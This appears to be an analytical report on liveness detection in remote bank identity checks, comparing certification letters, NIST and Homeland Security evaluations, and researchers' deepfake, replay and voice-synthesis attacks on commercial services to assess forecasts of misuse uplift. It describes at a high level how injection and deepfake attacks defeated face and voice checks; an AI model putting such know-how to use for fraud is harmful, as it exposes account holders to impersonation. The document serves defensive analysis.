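# What the liveness-detection arms race in finance shows about forecasting generative misuse uplift

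## How remote face checks work and what a successful forecast would be

Remote identity verification means confirming who a customer is over the internet, usually from a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. Banks, lenders and cryptocurrency exchanges use it to open accounts for people their staff never meet. It is part of the "know your customer" checks, which firms use to establish who their customers are and what risks they pose. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes the common minimum as validating a government identity document and comparing a live image of the applicant's face with it. Attackers have more openings, according to the report, where the checks run without human supervision.

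Generative AI can produce convincing images of faces and documents that no camera ever recorded. Criminals can use these images to try to fool remote face checks, laboratories can measure how well the checks withstand them, and forecasters can predict what will happen. Remote face checks are therefore a useful case for studying how much people can learn about future harm by testing what an AI tool can do.

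### One application, from photograph to account

A customer, Ana, opens an account on her phone with no staff watching. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) split the work of checking her identity into resolution (working out which person she claims to be), validation (checking that the documents and details are genuine), verification (checking that they belong to her) and enrolment. NIST writes for federal agencies and other organisations that check identities, and offers this sequence as a common example, so a bank may arrange the steps differently.

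Ana types in her details and photographs her driving licence. Software compares the data in the barcode with the printed text and looks for signs that she photographed a physical card rather than a picture of one. The firm also checks her details against records it trusts. NIST allows an automated document check to accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones.

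Next she takes a selfie, and face-matching software compares it with the portrait on the licence to decide whether both show the same person. NIST wants no more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons, and no more than one failure in 100 to match a person with their own portrait. These limits are demanding, but they assume that people show the camera their own faces. If a stranger held up a good photograph of Ana, even a perfect face matcher would accept it, because the photograph does show Ana.

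Remote face checks therefore use liveness detection, which determines whether a biometric sample (here, an image of a face) comes from a live person present at capture. In active liveness detection, the customer has to do something on request, such as blink or turn her head, and an attacker has to produce the same response. In passive liveness detection, she does nothing special, and software classifies the images without a requested action. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) also distinguishes software that works only on ordinary images from systems that use extra hardware, such as a near-infrared sensor. A phone may have such hardware, but a bank can't count on it when it receives a picture from an unknown device.

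The process involves three separate decisions, and a service can be good at one and poor at another. ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, set a separate goal for each: to confirm that the face is live and nobody has tampered with it, that the document is authentic and in the applicant's possession, and that the face matches the document. The US Department of Homeland Security also tests document authentication, selfie matching and liveness detection on separate tracks, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T reveals liveness detection track details for remote ID validation assessment*.

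NIST recommends other fraud checks alongside the face check. These include whether Ana's phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long her email account has existed, and whether the device used to apply appears repeatedly in other applications or in earlier fraud reports. After a successful application, the firm must also send a notice to an address or phone number it has validated, with instructions for disputing the application. If an impostor has applied in Ana's name, she may learn of it from this notice.

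The bank then monitors the account in use, and can question a payment, delay it, or freeze the account. NIST's guidelines don't cover this stage, but it matters here because a criminal who beats the face check has an account but hasn't yet gained any money.

### Two places where a false image can enter

An attacker can put the false image in front of the camera or behind it.

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the ISO/IEC international standard for testing defences against such attacks, defines one as a presentation to the capture system "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". The camera works normally and records what is physically in front of it.

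In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the real camera by feeding false images into the system electronically. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European standards committee CEN, defines this as replacing the original sample before feature extraction, the step in which software turns a face into measurements to compare. An attacker can also inject a false image of the document.

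The word "deepfake" causes some confusion because it refers to a kind of image, while presentation and injection are routes for delivering one. If an attacker plays a synthetic video on a tablet and holds the tablet up to the phone, that is a presentation attack. Replacing the camera's feed with the same video is an injection attack, and it removes the clues that give away a tablet (its frame, the hands around it, reflections on the glass).

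A defence against one route may do little against the other. NIST warns that comparing faces doesn't prevent injection. Liveness detection helps somewhat, because the attacker must then both get the forged video into the channel and make it pass as a live person. NIST considers this insufficient, so it also requires firms to look for evidence that the images come from a genuine sensor and to analyse them for signs of forgery. ANSSI and BSI similarly want any system that uses video to have both presentation attack detection and injection attack detection. A good test score against masks and photographs therefore doesn't show how well a system resists injection, which the ISO/IEC standard doesn't cover.

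### Two error rates and one threshold

A liveness detector can mistakenly accept an attack or reject a real customer. The attack miss rate, or APCER (attack presentation classification error rate), is the share of presentation attacks of a given type that the detector accepts as genuine. The false rejection rate, or BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate), is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks.

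The two are connected because the detector doesn't really produce a yes or a no. In the tests that Ngan and colleagues ran, each algorithm gave every image a score between −1 (certainly genuine) and +1 (certainly an attack). Someone then has to choose a threshold *T*, and the system treats every score at or above *T* as an attack. So:

- APCER(*T*) = attack scores below *T*, divided by all attacks of that type
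- BPCER(*T*) = genuine scores at or above *T*, divided by all genuine presentations

In an invented example, a laboratory tests a detector on 1,000 genuine selfies and 200 printed photographs and counts the errors at three thresholds.

| Threshold *T* | Genuine selfies rejected | BPCER | Photographs accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 20 of 200 | 10% |
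| 0.2 | 80 of 1,000 | 8% | 2 of 200 | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but rejects more genuine customers, and raising it does the reverse, so either rate means little on its own. Ngan and colleagues therefore report two standard combinations. The first is the APCER when the BPCER is 1%, which suits places where delays are a serious problem, such as automatic border gates. The second is the BPCER when the APCER is 1%, which suits cases where a missed fraud is expensive, such as access to a bank account. The imaginary detector above scores 10% on the first measure and 8% on the second, and its vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

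The rarity of attacks also affects the choice of threshold. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 are attacks with printed photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, the bank turns away 999 honest customers and lets 10 attackers past. At 0.2, it turns away 7,992 and lets 1 past. To stop nine more attackers, the bank rejects nearly 7,000 more honest customers, who then try again, go to manual review or give up. A bank might reasonably choose the higher threshold, and an outsider who knows only the laboratory result can't tell which one it chose.

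The phrase "of a given type" in the definition of APCER also matters. ISO/IEC give the example of two systems that each face ten types of attack, with a hundred attacks of each type. The first detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The second catches 85% of every type. The first has the better average but is less secure, because professional attackers don't choose types at random, and one who discovers the tenth type will get in every time.

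NIST sets its own limit on a related measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the whole system, including face matching, accepts it. The limit requires that fewer than 7% of impostor presentations succeed. It applies to test results and is not an estimate of how many criminals succeed.

### What a forecast could get right

A test like the one in the table is a capability evaluation. It measures what a tool or attacker can do under set conditions, or what a defence can stop. People often treat the results as predictions about crime. But a prediction such as "criminals will use deepfakes to get past bank checks" could mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence to confirm it.

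1. The attack is possible. One properly documented success settles this.
2. Criminals will try it. The evidence here is attempts, whether or not they work.
3. It will succeed at some rate. Now one needs both the successes and the attempts, which is awkward, because an attack that nobody notices sits in the bank's records as an ordinary customer.
4. It will cost victims some amount of money. One has to trace losses to this attack in particular. Some of the harm won't look like a loss at all: the World Economic Forum lists money laundering alongside loan fraud among the purposes of such accounts, and a bank may lose nothing directly on an account that criminals use to move other people's money.
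5. It will happen by a certain date. A forecaster who gives no date can always say that the event is still on its way.

Capability evaluations are best at showing that an attack is possible, as when a competent tester gets a photograph past a detector. According to ISO/IEC, an APCER above zero proves only that the attack can succeed, and a different tester might get a higher or lower figure. Failed attempts prove less. If a laboratory makes 200 independent attempts and none works, its true success rate with that attack could still be about 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence bound), and the result doesn't apply to attacks the laboratory never tried.

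The gap between possibility and money is easy to see if one writes the loss as a product:

losses = attempts × share that pass the liveness check × share of those that pass everything else and pay out × average loss

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts, 10% pass the liveness check, a tenth of those yield money, and the average haul is $5,000, for a total of $50,000. With 100,000 attempts, the total is $5 million, even though the pass rate measured in the laboratory is still 10%. The laboratory test supplies at most one of the four factors. Whether criminals make the attempts depends on what the attack costs them and what else they could do with their time. The formula also does not include the date of the first attempt.

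A forecaster can be right that an attack is possible but badly wrong about its scale, or right about both and wrong about the timing by five years. Scoring a forecast fairly requires knowing which of these the forecaster was trying to predict. The forecast must also be specific enough that it could have turned out false. "Deepfakes pose a growing threat to banks" is too vague to score because it is compatible with nearly any future.

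Misuse uplift is the increase in harm, success or ease that a technology gives wrongdoers over what they could do without it. If attackers get past a check 4 times in 100 with ordinary photographs and 10 times in 100 with generated video, the uplift in success is 6 percentage points. If the success rate stays at 4 in 100 but an attack that used to take a day now takes an hour, the uplift is in ease. If a gang that used to open accounts with stolen documents and a lookalike switches to generated video, the number of deepfake cases goes up, but the harm may not change. A count of deepfake incidents therefore does not measure uplift, although it is often the only number available.

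Defender lead time is the time between a public warning that a particular attack works and the first criminal use of that attack. General concern about deepfakes doesn't count as a warning. If researchers demonstrate an attack in March and police date the first criminal use to November, the lead time is eight months. If investigators later find a case from January of the same year, the lead time becomes minus two months, because criminals were using the attack before the researchers demonstrated it. Newly discovered crimes can shorten a lead time but never lengthen it, so a long one may be an overestimate when the crime is hard to detect.

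## Laboratory and government tests of liveness detection

Most public test results on liveness detection come from commercial laboratories that certify products, from NIST, and from the US Department of Homeland Security. The results don't agree very well. The commercial laboratories often report that none of their attacks succeeded, but in the latest Homeland Security test, eleven of the twelve passive systems let through more attacks than the department would tolerate.

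### What a certificate covers

The laboratories work to ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the presentation attack standard described earlier. The standard specifies how to measure and report a detector's performance, and it classifies the known types of attack. It covers only attacks at the capture device, so it excludes injection as well as "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment". A product can therefore comply with the standard and still be part of a service that criminals get into by another route.

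iBeta, a laboratory in Colorado that NIST has accredited for this work, tests at three levels, which differ in how much time, money and skill the tester can spend on the false face. iBeta's *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a test at the lowest level. The tester used only simple, readily available methods and had at most eight hours for each type of attack. Within each type, one genuine presentation alternated with three fakes, up to a total of 50 genuine presentations and 150 attacks. None of the 900 attacks succeeded. The people whose faces the tester copied were cooperating, and supplied high-quality photographs and videos of themselves, so in this respect the tester had an easier job than most criminals.

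At Level 2, the tester uses five types of attack costing up to $300 each, according to Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2*. These can include silicone, latex or resin masks. iBeta's *Identy PAD Level 2 Conformance Letter* (2025) reports that the laboratory made 150 attacks of each type on each of two phones, and all 1,500 failed.

iBeta introduced Level 3 in June 2025, for faces only. A sponsored post on a trade news site, Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, describes custom-made, hyper-realistic masks, other objects that artists made to mimic the movements an active check asks for, and lighting that the tester adjusts to suit the target. The test stands in for an attacker with good funding and a lot of background knowledge. In iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026), the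 tester had up to 56 hours for each of three attack types and made 150 attacks of each type on each of two phones. Again none of them worked.

iBeta's Level 3 test was partly a response to fraud with AI-generated faces, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. But the tester puts something in front of a working camera, so passing Level 3 doesn't show whether a system can detect injected faces.

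The letters also give only the attack miss rate, leaving the false rejection rate to a separate final report. As the earlier example with three thresholds showed, a detector can catch nearly every attack if it turns away enough honest customers. Biometric Update's *Daon and Innovatrics each ace biometric PAD tests by iBeta* reports two perfect scores from tests with the false rejection rate set at 15%, a rate few banks would want for genuine applicants.

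The amount of testing behind a "Level 3" result varies between laboratories, so a buyer can't tell from the label alone how much testing a product received. iBeta made 900 attacks on Incode's product. BixeLab made 100, using four types of attack and the faces of five people, according to Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab*. A third laboratory, Ingenium, made 1,900 attempts with 190 different objects on a product from the US company Paravision, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision biometric liveness detection reaches PAD Level 3 in Ingenium evaluation*.

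### What zero successes can prove

If an attack really succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get the 95% upper bound, one looks for the value of *p* at which a clean sheet would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

For 300 attempts this gives 0.99%. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests.

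| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.3% |

Incode's 900 attacks were of three types, so the last row does not give the bound for any one type. Each type had 300 attempts across both phones, which gives a bound of 1%, or 150 on a single phone, which gives 2%. If BixeLab divided its 100 attacks equally among four types, each type had only 25 attempts, and the bound is 11%.

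The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they probably aren't. If a tester makes 150 attempts with ten masks, and each mask either always works or never does, the effective sample size is only ten, and the bound rises from 2% to about 26%. Ingenium's test with 190 different objects is therefore more informative than the same number of attempts with a handful of objects.

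The true rate may well be zero, since an upper bound isn't an estimate. But the difference between zero and 1% can matter a lot to a forecaster. If the true success rate is 1%, a gang that makes 1,000 attempts can expect about ten to pass the liveness check. In iBeta's *Biometric Spoofing/PAD Testing*, the company's then director of biometrics makes the modest claim that the results are "an indication as to how susceptible the system is to bad actors".

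### NIST's 2023 evaluation

In early 2023, NIST invited developers worldwide to submit up to two algorithms each, free of charge. It received 82 from 45 developers and ran them on about 20,000 attack samples and 21,000 genuine ones, mostly still photographs. Ngan and colleagues kept the images on NIST's computers so that no developer could train on them. They tested only passive software that works on ordinary pictures, and they excluded injection attacks. The results are unusually detailed, but they are a poor guide to what banks use today because they are more than three years old and concern prototypes.

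The evaluation covered nine kinds of attack that others had already described publicly. NIST named only the kinds that several developers could detect well, and identified the rest only by number. The table covers impersonation, in which the attacker tries to look like a specific other person. It shows how often the best and tenth-best algorithms missed an attack when their false rejection rate was 1%.

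| Attack | Best algorithm missed | Tenth-best missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs and screens | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone masks | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% |

Four algorithms caught all 1,417 prints and screens. Most of those pictures showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the subject's hands. When NIST zoomed in to crop these out, every algorithm's error rate rose, sometimes by a lot. One of the four, from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics, didn't make the top ten on the zoomed pictures, so it missed about 6% or more of them.

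No algorithm detected type 4 attacks well. Even the best one had to reject 20% of genuine users to reduce its misses to 1%. None of the attacks was new, so developers could have prepared for this one, but they either hadn't tried or hadn't succeeded.

The evaluation also had a task for evasion, in which a person only wants to avoid being recognised. This matters to a bank because a customer it has barred may come back under another name. The results were generally worse. On type 4, the best algorithm missed 62% of attacks. On type 5, one of the two algorithms from Kakao Brain, a South Korean developer, missed no attacks and the other missed 2%, while the next best missed 34%. Algorithms that detected one kind of attack well evidently didn't always detect the others, and different developers' algorithms missed different kinds. When Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more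 accurate algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every kind of impersonation attack.

### The Homeland Security tests

The Department of Homeland Security has tested liveness detection twice at a facility in Maryland, with new volunteers and new attacks each time. For the 2024 round, which it called a demonstration, it chose six active and fifteen passive systems that it considered broadly representative of the state of the art. About 660 people took part, and the testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks.

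The department tested the active systems on live volunteers and live attacks, and the passive systems on images it had already collected. It asked vendors to aim for a false rejection rate of 1% and set a benchmark of below 3% for both kinds of error, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. The department also recorded each system's worst result across different phones and attack types, so a vendor couldn't hide a weakness behind a good average.

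Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, though the median system missed only 2%. The active systems were tested on two phone platforms. Of the twelve combinations of system and platform, ten met the benchmark against the simplest class of attack, but only six met it against the two more sophisticated classes.

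The active systems traded convenience for security. None met the benchmark for false rejections, and their rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%. Errors were more common for people aged 46 and over (20%) than for younger adults (9%). The median passive system made no errors on genuine users, though the worst accepted only 62% of them.

These figures cover only the liveness check, and an applicant must also pass the document check and face matching. If each of the three independently accepted 95% of honest people, only about 86% would pass them all. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometric centre, said only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of systems verified at least 90% of legitimate users. A firm that loses this many customers has a strong reason to make at least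 one of the checks less strict.

The department followed the demonstration with a "rally" in 2025, and the liveness results came out in 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active and twelve passive systems. The department set a threshold and a more demanding goal for each measure.

Among the active systems, three met the threshold for missed attacks and two met the 5% threshold for false rejections. Idemia's system passed on every measure, missing 3.3% of attacks and rejecting 4.8% of genuine users. Of the twelve passive systems, eight met the threshold for false rejections, but only Paravision's met the threshold for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.

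The best passive system did very well on both measures at once, which undercuts the idea that passive liveness detection is inherently weak, although the typical system did not do as well. For a forecast of how secure banks are, the typical system is more relevant than the best one, and the systems banks have bought are more relevant still, but the results don't show which those are. The two rounds also don't establish that passive detection got worse between 2024 and 2025, since the entrants, the attacks and the pass marks may all have changed.

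### Genuine customers in poor light

In the 2024 demonstration, staff supervised image collection for the passive systems, and the lighting was good. Real customers often apply in poor light and without supervision. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these conditions affect detection.

Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems, eight of which were already in operational use, on selfies that 634 paid volunteers took with three models of phone in September 2024. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. The researchers checked whether each system's highest rejection rate across the three phones stayed below 3%. They also fitted a statistical model to estimate how often a typical system would reject a genuine user in each condition.

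| Condition | Systems below 3% on every phone | Typical system's false rejection rate, from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 7 of 9 (78%) | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture, with no help from staff | 4 of 9 (44%) | 2.8% |
| Low light, with staff guiding the volunteer | 1 of 9 (11%) | 5.4% |

Some results were far worse than the average. One system rejected no genuine users in office light on any phone, but in low light it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone 14 and only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Another rejected up to 44% even in office light. In the model, performance varied almost as much between phones as between vendors. The test covered only three kinds of phone, far fewer than a bank's customers own.

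With only nine systems, each one accounts for 11 percentage points, so the percentages are rough. The effect of automatic capture is hard to isolate because the light in that scenario also had a warmer colour and came from a different direction. The effect of low light is easier to isolate because staff guided the volunteers in the same way in both lighting conditions.

The study included no attacks, so the fall from 78% to 11% doesn't show a loss of security, but it could lead to one. Howard and colleagues point out that most people who use a remote check are genuine, so its owner feels pressure to stop rejecting them. If the owner raises the threshold to accept more customers in dark rooms, the system will also miss more attacks in good light. This would happen even if fraudsters changed nothing, and a laboratory test of the product at its original threshold wouldn't detect it.

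### Familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Academic researchers usually test passive detectors on public collections of genuine and fake faces. An early collection, from 2010, had photographs of 15 people. Later collections added replayed video, masks, more cameras and more varied lighting. Some also came with rules for testing a detector on conditions or attack materials that it hadn't seen in training.

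Developers can train on these collections because they are public. Howard and colleagues warn that a detector does better on data it was trained on than on unseen data from real use, which limits the value of public collections for judging commercial systems. They don't quantify the gap. NIST's zoomed pictures suggest one way it could arise. A detector that has learned to rely on hands and the edge of a tablet will do very well when they are visible and worse when they aren't, even though the face on the screen is the same.

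NIST tested the algorithms on unfamiliar pictures of publicly documented attacks, and some of those attacks still got past most of the algorithms. A criminal can also use an attack that nobody has documented, and even NIST's results may overstate how well the algorithms would detect it. A high score on a public collection is weaker evidence than either NIST's or Homeland Security's results, because developers may have trained the detector on the same attacks and pictures.

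### Why certificates and government tests disagree

Incode, which passed iBeta's Level 3 test with no misses, also entered the 2025 rally. Incode reports that its system had the second-lowest miss rate among passive systems. Only Paravision's passive system met the threshold, so Incode's must have fallen short. Idemia's active system passed with a miss rate of 3.3%, so if the department used the same threshold for passive systems, Incode's miss rate was above 3.3%.

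Bad luck is a poor explanation for iBeta's result. If an attack type had a true success rate of 3.3%, the chance of 300 independent failures in a row would be less than 1 in 20,000. It is much more likely that the two tests measured different things.

The two tests may also have covered different versions of Incode's software. iBeta ran its test in January and February 2026, after the rally, and Incode could have improved its product in between. If it did, the results don't contradict each other.

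The attacks also differed, because each tester makes or buys its own masks. A system that fails to detect one kind of mask can get a perfect score at a laboratory that uses another. BixeLab similarly says in Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation* that the results behind its own certificates apply only to the attack objects, method and implementation tested, and that people often quote them outside those conditions.

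The tests may also have used different thresholds. The hypothetical detector from the earlier table could score very well at a laboratory that accepts a false rejection rate of 15%, but it would fail Homeland Security's test, which requires both error rates to be low at once.

iBeta also tests a whole application on a phone, which can refuse a picture before the liveness algorithm makes its decision. A passive system that receives ready-made images, as in the 2024 demonstration, gets no such help. This could make the same algorithm look stronger in the laboratory, and for a bank that uses the whole application, the laboratory's result might be the more relevant one.

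According to iBeta's sponsored post, a company that fails can retry twice during the preparatory review and once during the test. Suppose a detector misses 1% of one attack type and never misses the others. It has a 22% chance of catching all 150 attacks of that type in a test, and a 39% chance of doing so at least once if it gets one retry. Companies presumably fix what went wrong between tests, which is good for security, but a confirmation letter describes only the successful test.

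The results don't always conflict. According to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, Identy, the company in the Level 2 letter, also let no attacks through in the rally. However, it rejected 6% of genuine users and so missed that threshold. Paravision passed Ingenium's Level 3 test and had the best passive system in the rally. ID R&D, whose algorithms led NIST's test on prints and screens, also stopped every attack in the 2024 demonstration, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*.

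These cases suggest that systems that do well in one test tend to do well in another, but they are a biased sample. Homeland Security doesn't name the entrants, and a company has little reason to reveal a bad score. We would need to know how many of the anonymous systems that did badly also held certificates to tell how well certificates predict performance in the government tests.

### The case for narrow tests

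Despite their problems, controlled laboratory tests can't be replaced by the studies that exist of live services. In live use, nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed, so nobody can calculate the miss rate. The attackers, phones and software also change from month to month, so if fraud rises it is hard to tell which of them was responsible.

A fixed set of images avoids these problems. Ngan and colleagues chose to test offline so that they could run every algorithm on the same pictures, in a test that is large and repeatable. NIST had 4,573 pictures of type 7 impersonation attacks, while iBeta makes 150 attacks per type on a phone. When one algorithm does better than another on the same pictures, the difference comes from the algorithms and not from the skill of that day's tester. Repeating the test a year later would also show whether detection had improved, which the two Homeland Security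 rounds can't show reliably.

Narrow tests are also good at finding causes. NIST could change only the framing of a picture and see the error rate rise, and Howard and colleagues could lower only the lighting. A test in fully realistic conditions would vary framing, lighting, phone and user together, so a vendor who did badly would have little idea what to fix.

The main danger is that developers learn to pass the test without getting better at the task. NIST tried to limit this by keeping the images secret and withholding the names of the attacks that most algorithms missed. But a bank that reads about an attack identified only as "type 4" can't check whether its supplier detects it.

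Narrow tests can also catch very bad products with little effort. The system that missed 88% of screens and printouts in the 2024 demonstration is one example. If each attempt to fool it has an 88% chance of success, the chance that three in a row fail is 0.12³, or about 1 in 580. A tester with a printer and a tablet would almost certainly have found the problem within a few minutes.

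## Researchers' attacks on services already in use

Most of the tests described so far used presentation attacks and had the vendors' cooperation. Other researchers have attacked commercial services without the vendors' help, mostly by injection. Most of this work dates from 2022 and 2023, so it is better evidence of what defenders could have known then than of how secure a bank is today.

### Deepfakes and replays against the same services

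In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested liveness services from six leading Chinese cloud vendors. A client company sends the vendor a customer's picture or video and gets back a verdict, so a weakness in one vendor's service can affect every app that uses it. The researchers chose the vendors for their market position, paid for access, and used the vendors' recommended thresholds. They assumed the attacker had one photograph of the victim and no inside knowledge of the service.

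The researchers made fakes with six deepfake methods. They counted a fake as successful only if it passed liveness detection, face matching and, where the vendor had one, a separate deepfake detector.

Five vendors offered a check on a still photograph. The most effective attack method succeeded in 56% of tries against the most resistant vendor and in over 95% against two others. Five vendors also offered a check on a short video in which the customer does nothing special. The best attack method for each vendor succeeded in over 40% of tries against these video checks, and in over 90% at one vendor.

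Asking the customer to move or speak helped less than one might expect. About 80% of the deepfakes passed one vendor's check on requested movements, whether the vendor asked for one movement or four. Another vendor's check on spoken digits stopped every deepfake in the first round, but about 60% passed after the researchers adapted the attack.

Success depended heavily on the deepfake method. Some methods never got past a service that another method often defeated. The researchers' first results also understated what they could do with further work, which raised one method's success rate from 22% to 92% at one vendor and from 5% to 20% at another.

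Li and colleagues also tested ordinary replays of a victim's picture or video against two vendors, which the paper calls BD and TC. The table lists these replays alongside the deepfakes and the genuine pictures and videos that the researchers sent to the same services.

| Check | Replays that passed | Deepfakes that passed (best method) | Genuine samples that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still photograph, BD | 2.5% | 78% | 68% |
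| Still photograph, TC | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Short video, BD | 4.9% | over 40% | 25% |
| Short video, TC | 0% | over 40% | 72% |

These services had defences suited to replays and were fairly secure against them, but that success was almost no guide to how they would do against the new attack. Someone who had seen only the replay results would have overestimated their security. The replay test may have been small (a rate of 2.5% would fit one success in 40 tries, and zero in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%), but the gap between the results for the two attacks is much too large for a small sample to explain.

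Deepfakes also succeeded outside China, in 52% to 90% of tries against four services from vendors in Germany, France and South Korea. The German vendor had passed tests at two levels of difficulty under the ISO/IEC presentation attack standard. Of the deepfakes, 84% passed its basic check and 82% passed the version with requested movements. These results don't contradict the certificate, because the standard doesn't cover injection.

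### How much of the gap came from deepfakes

Two things changed between the 2.5% and 78% results, so the difference doesn't measure the uplift from deepfakes alone. The replays were copies of a picture or video and carried traces of the copying, while the deepfakes were fresh files fed directly into the service.

The genuine samples help separate the effect of injecting an image from the effect of generating one. At BD, 68% of genuine photographs passed when the researchers submitted them directly, so an attacker who could inject those pictures would not have needed a deepfake. For the deepfake test, the researchers used photographs that the service had rejected in their original form, and 78% of the resulting fakes passed. The deepfakes therefore raised the share of usable photographs from 68% to about 93% (68% plus 78% of the remaining 32%), an uplift of 25 percentage points. At TC, the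 same calculation shows a rise from 42% to about 74%. These are large effects, but at BD most of the advantage over a replay came from injecting the image rather than generating it.

Deepfakes probably matter more for video checks. An attacker may easily find a photograph of the victim, but is unlikely to find a video in which the victim makes the right movements or reads out the right digits. A deepfake method can produce that video from the photograph.

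The genuine samples came from research collections, and many of the photographs failed because of things like brightness and posture, so that column doesn't measure how often these services turn away real customers. Still, a check that accepts 25% of genuine videos and over 40% of deepfakes does not separate the two very well.

Li and colleagues then tested four apps in public use: an airline's, an insurer's, a financial technology company's and a city government's. Volunteers opened accounts and agreed to let the researchers attack them. The researchers got past the face check in all four apps, each of which had at least 15 million users or downloads. This is the closest the study came to a real crime, but five volunteers per app are too few to give a useful success rate. In a similar trial of four vendors' demonstration apps, the researchers failed to get past one.

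### A competitor's tests

A commercial test from the same year supports the same conclusion. Sensity's *Deepfakes vs biometric KYC verification* describes simulated injection attacks on identity checks already on the market. According to Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat*, Sensity attacked products from ten of the most widely adopted vendors, which it did not name. It fooled all five active liveness tests, four of the five passive ones, all five ID verification tests, and all four complete identity-check systems.

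These are counts of products, so they can't be compared directly with the success rates in the table. A product that failed on the first try and one that failed on the fiftieth would both count once. The counts are also small. If five products were chosen at random and all five failed, the true share of vulnerable products could still be as low as 55%, by the same kind of calculation that gave the upper bounds for the laboratory tests.

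Sensity had a commercial interest in the result. It sells identity checks with deepfake detection, and its account of the tests ends by inviting readers to get in touch about them. This is a good reason to be wary of which products it chose to test and of phrases like "severely vulnerable", but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because university researchers found much the same thing that year.

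### Attacks that needed no generative AI

In Germany, people can prove their identity by video, showing themselves and an identity document to an employee or to software. They use this method, known as Video-Ident, to open bank accounts, sign phone contracts and access their electronic health records.

*Praktischer Angriff auf Video-Ident* (Tschirsich, 2022), written for the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, presents an attack on video identification. Tschirsich defeated six services, fooling both human operators and software. With a test person's consent, he used the attack to open that person's health record, which contained prescriptions, diagnoses, sick notes and treatment documents. Nobody had detected the attacks before he published. According to erdgeist (2022), in *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident*, Tschirsich could in principle have opened the records of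 any of the 73 million people with public health insurance.

He did this with simple, long-established video techniques while, according to erdgeist, the world was worrying about polished deepfakes. The club thought an interested hobbyist could quickly do the same.

Studies of mobile apps also found easy ways to get past face checks. *Living a Lie* (2024) covers 18 commercial software libraries that app developers use to add face checks. More than half had security weaknesses that an attacker could exploit to forge an identity without a deepfake. The researchers scanned 18,096 apps, found 802 that contained a library they recognised, and estimated that the weaknesses affected about 40% of them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) reports that most of the apps examined, some with billions of downloads, were open to at least one of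 four types of attack. That work led to 14 entries in China's national vulnerability database.

These results complicate any estimate of misuse uplift, because a better deepfake adds little if criminals already have an easy way in. The uplift could also grow without any progress in AI if vendors closed the easier routes, leaving deepfakes as the best option left. Entrust, which sells identity checks, argues that something similar happens when verification systems get harder to beat and fraudsters turn to injection.

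### Voice authentication

Some banks recognise returning customers by their voices. These systems compare the caller's voice with a stored voiceprint and may also include a spoofing detector, which is roughly the voice equivalent of liveness detection for faces.

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner tested one commercial service, Amazon Connect Voice ID, and a number of research systems. Ordinary synthetic speech in the victim's voice passed Voice ID in 69% of tries. A version they altered to evade spoofing detectors passed in 65%, so the alteration did not help against Voice ID.

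Altering the speech made a large difference against the detectors themselves. The researchers tried 14 detectors from published research, and each accepted only about 2% to 4% of the ordinary synthetic speech but between 12% and 66% of the altered speech. As with the replays and deepfakes, a detector could do very well against the attack its developers had in mind and poorly against the next one.

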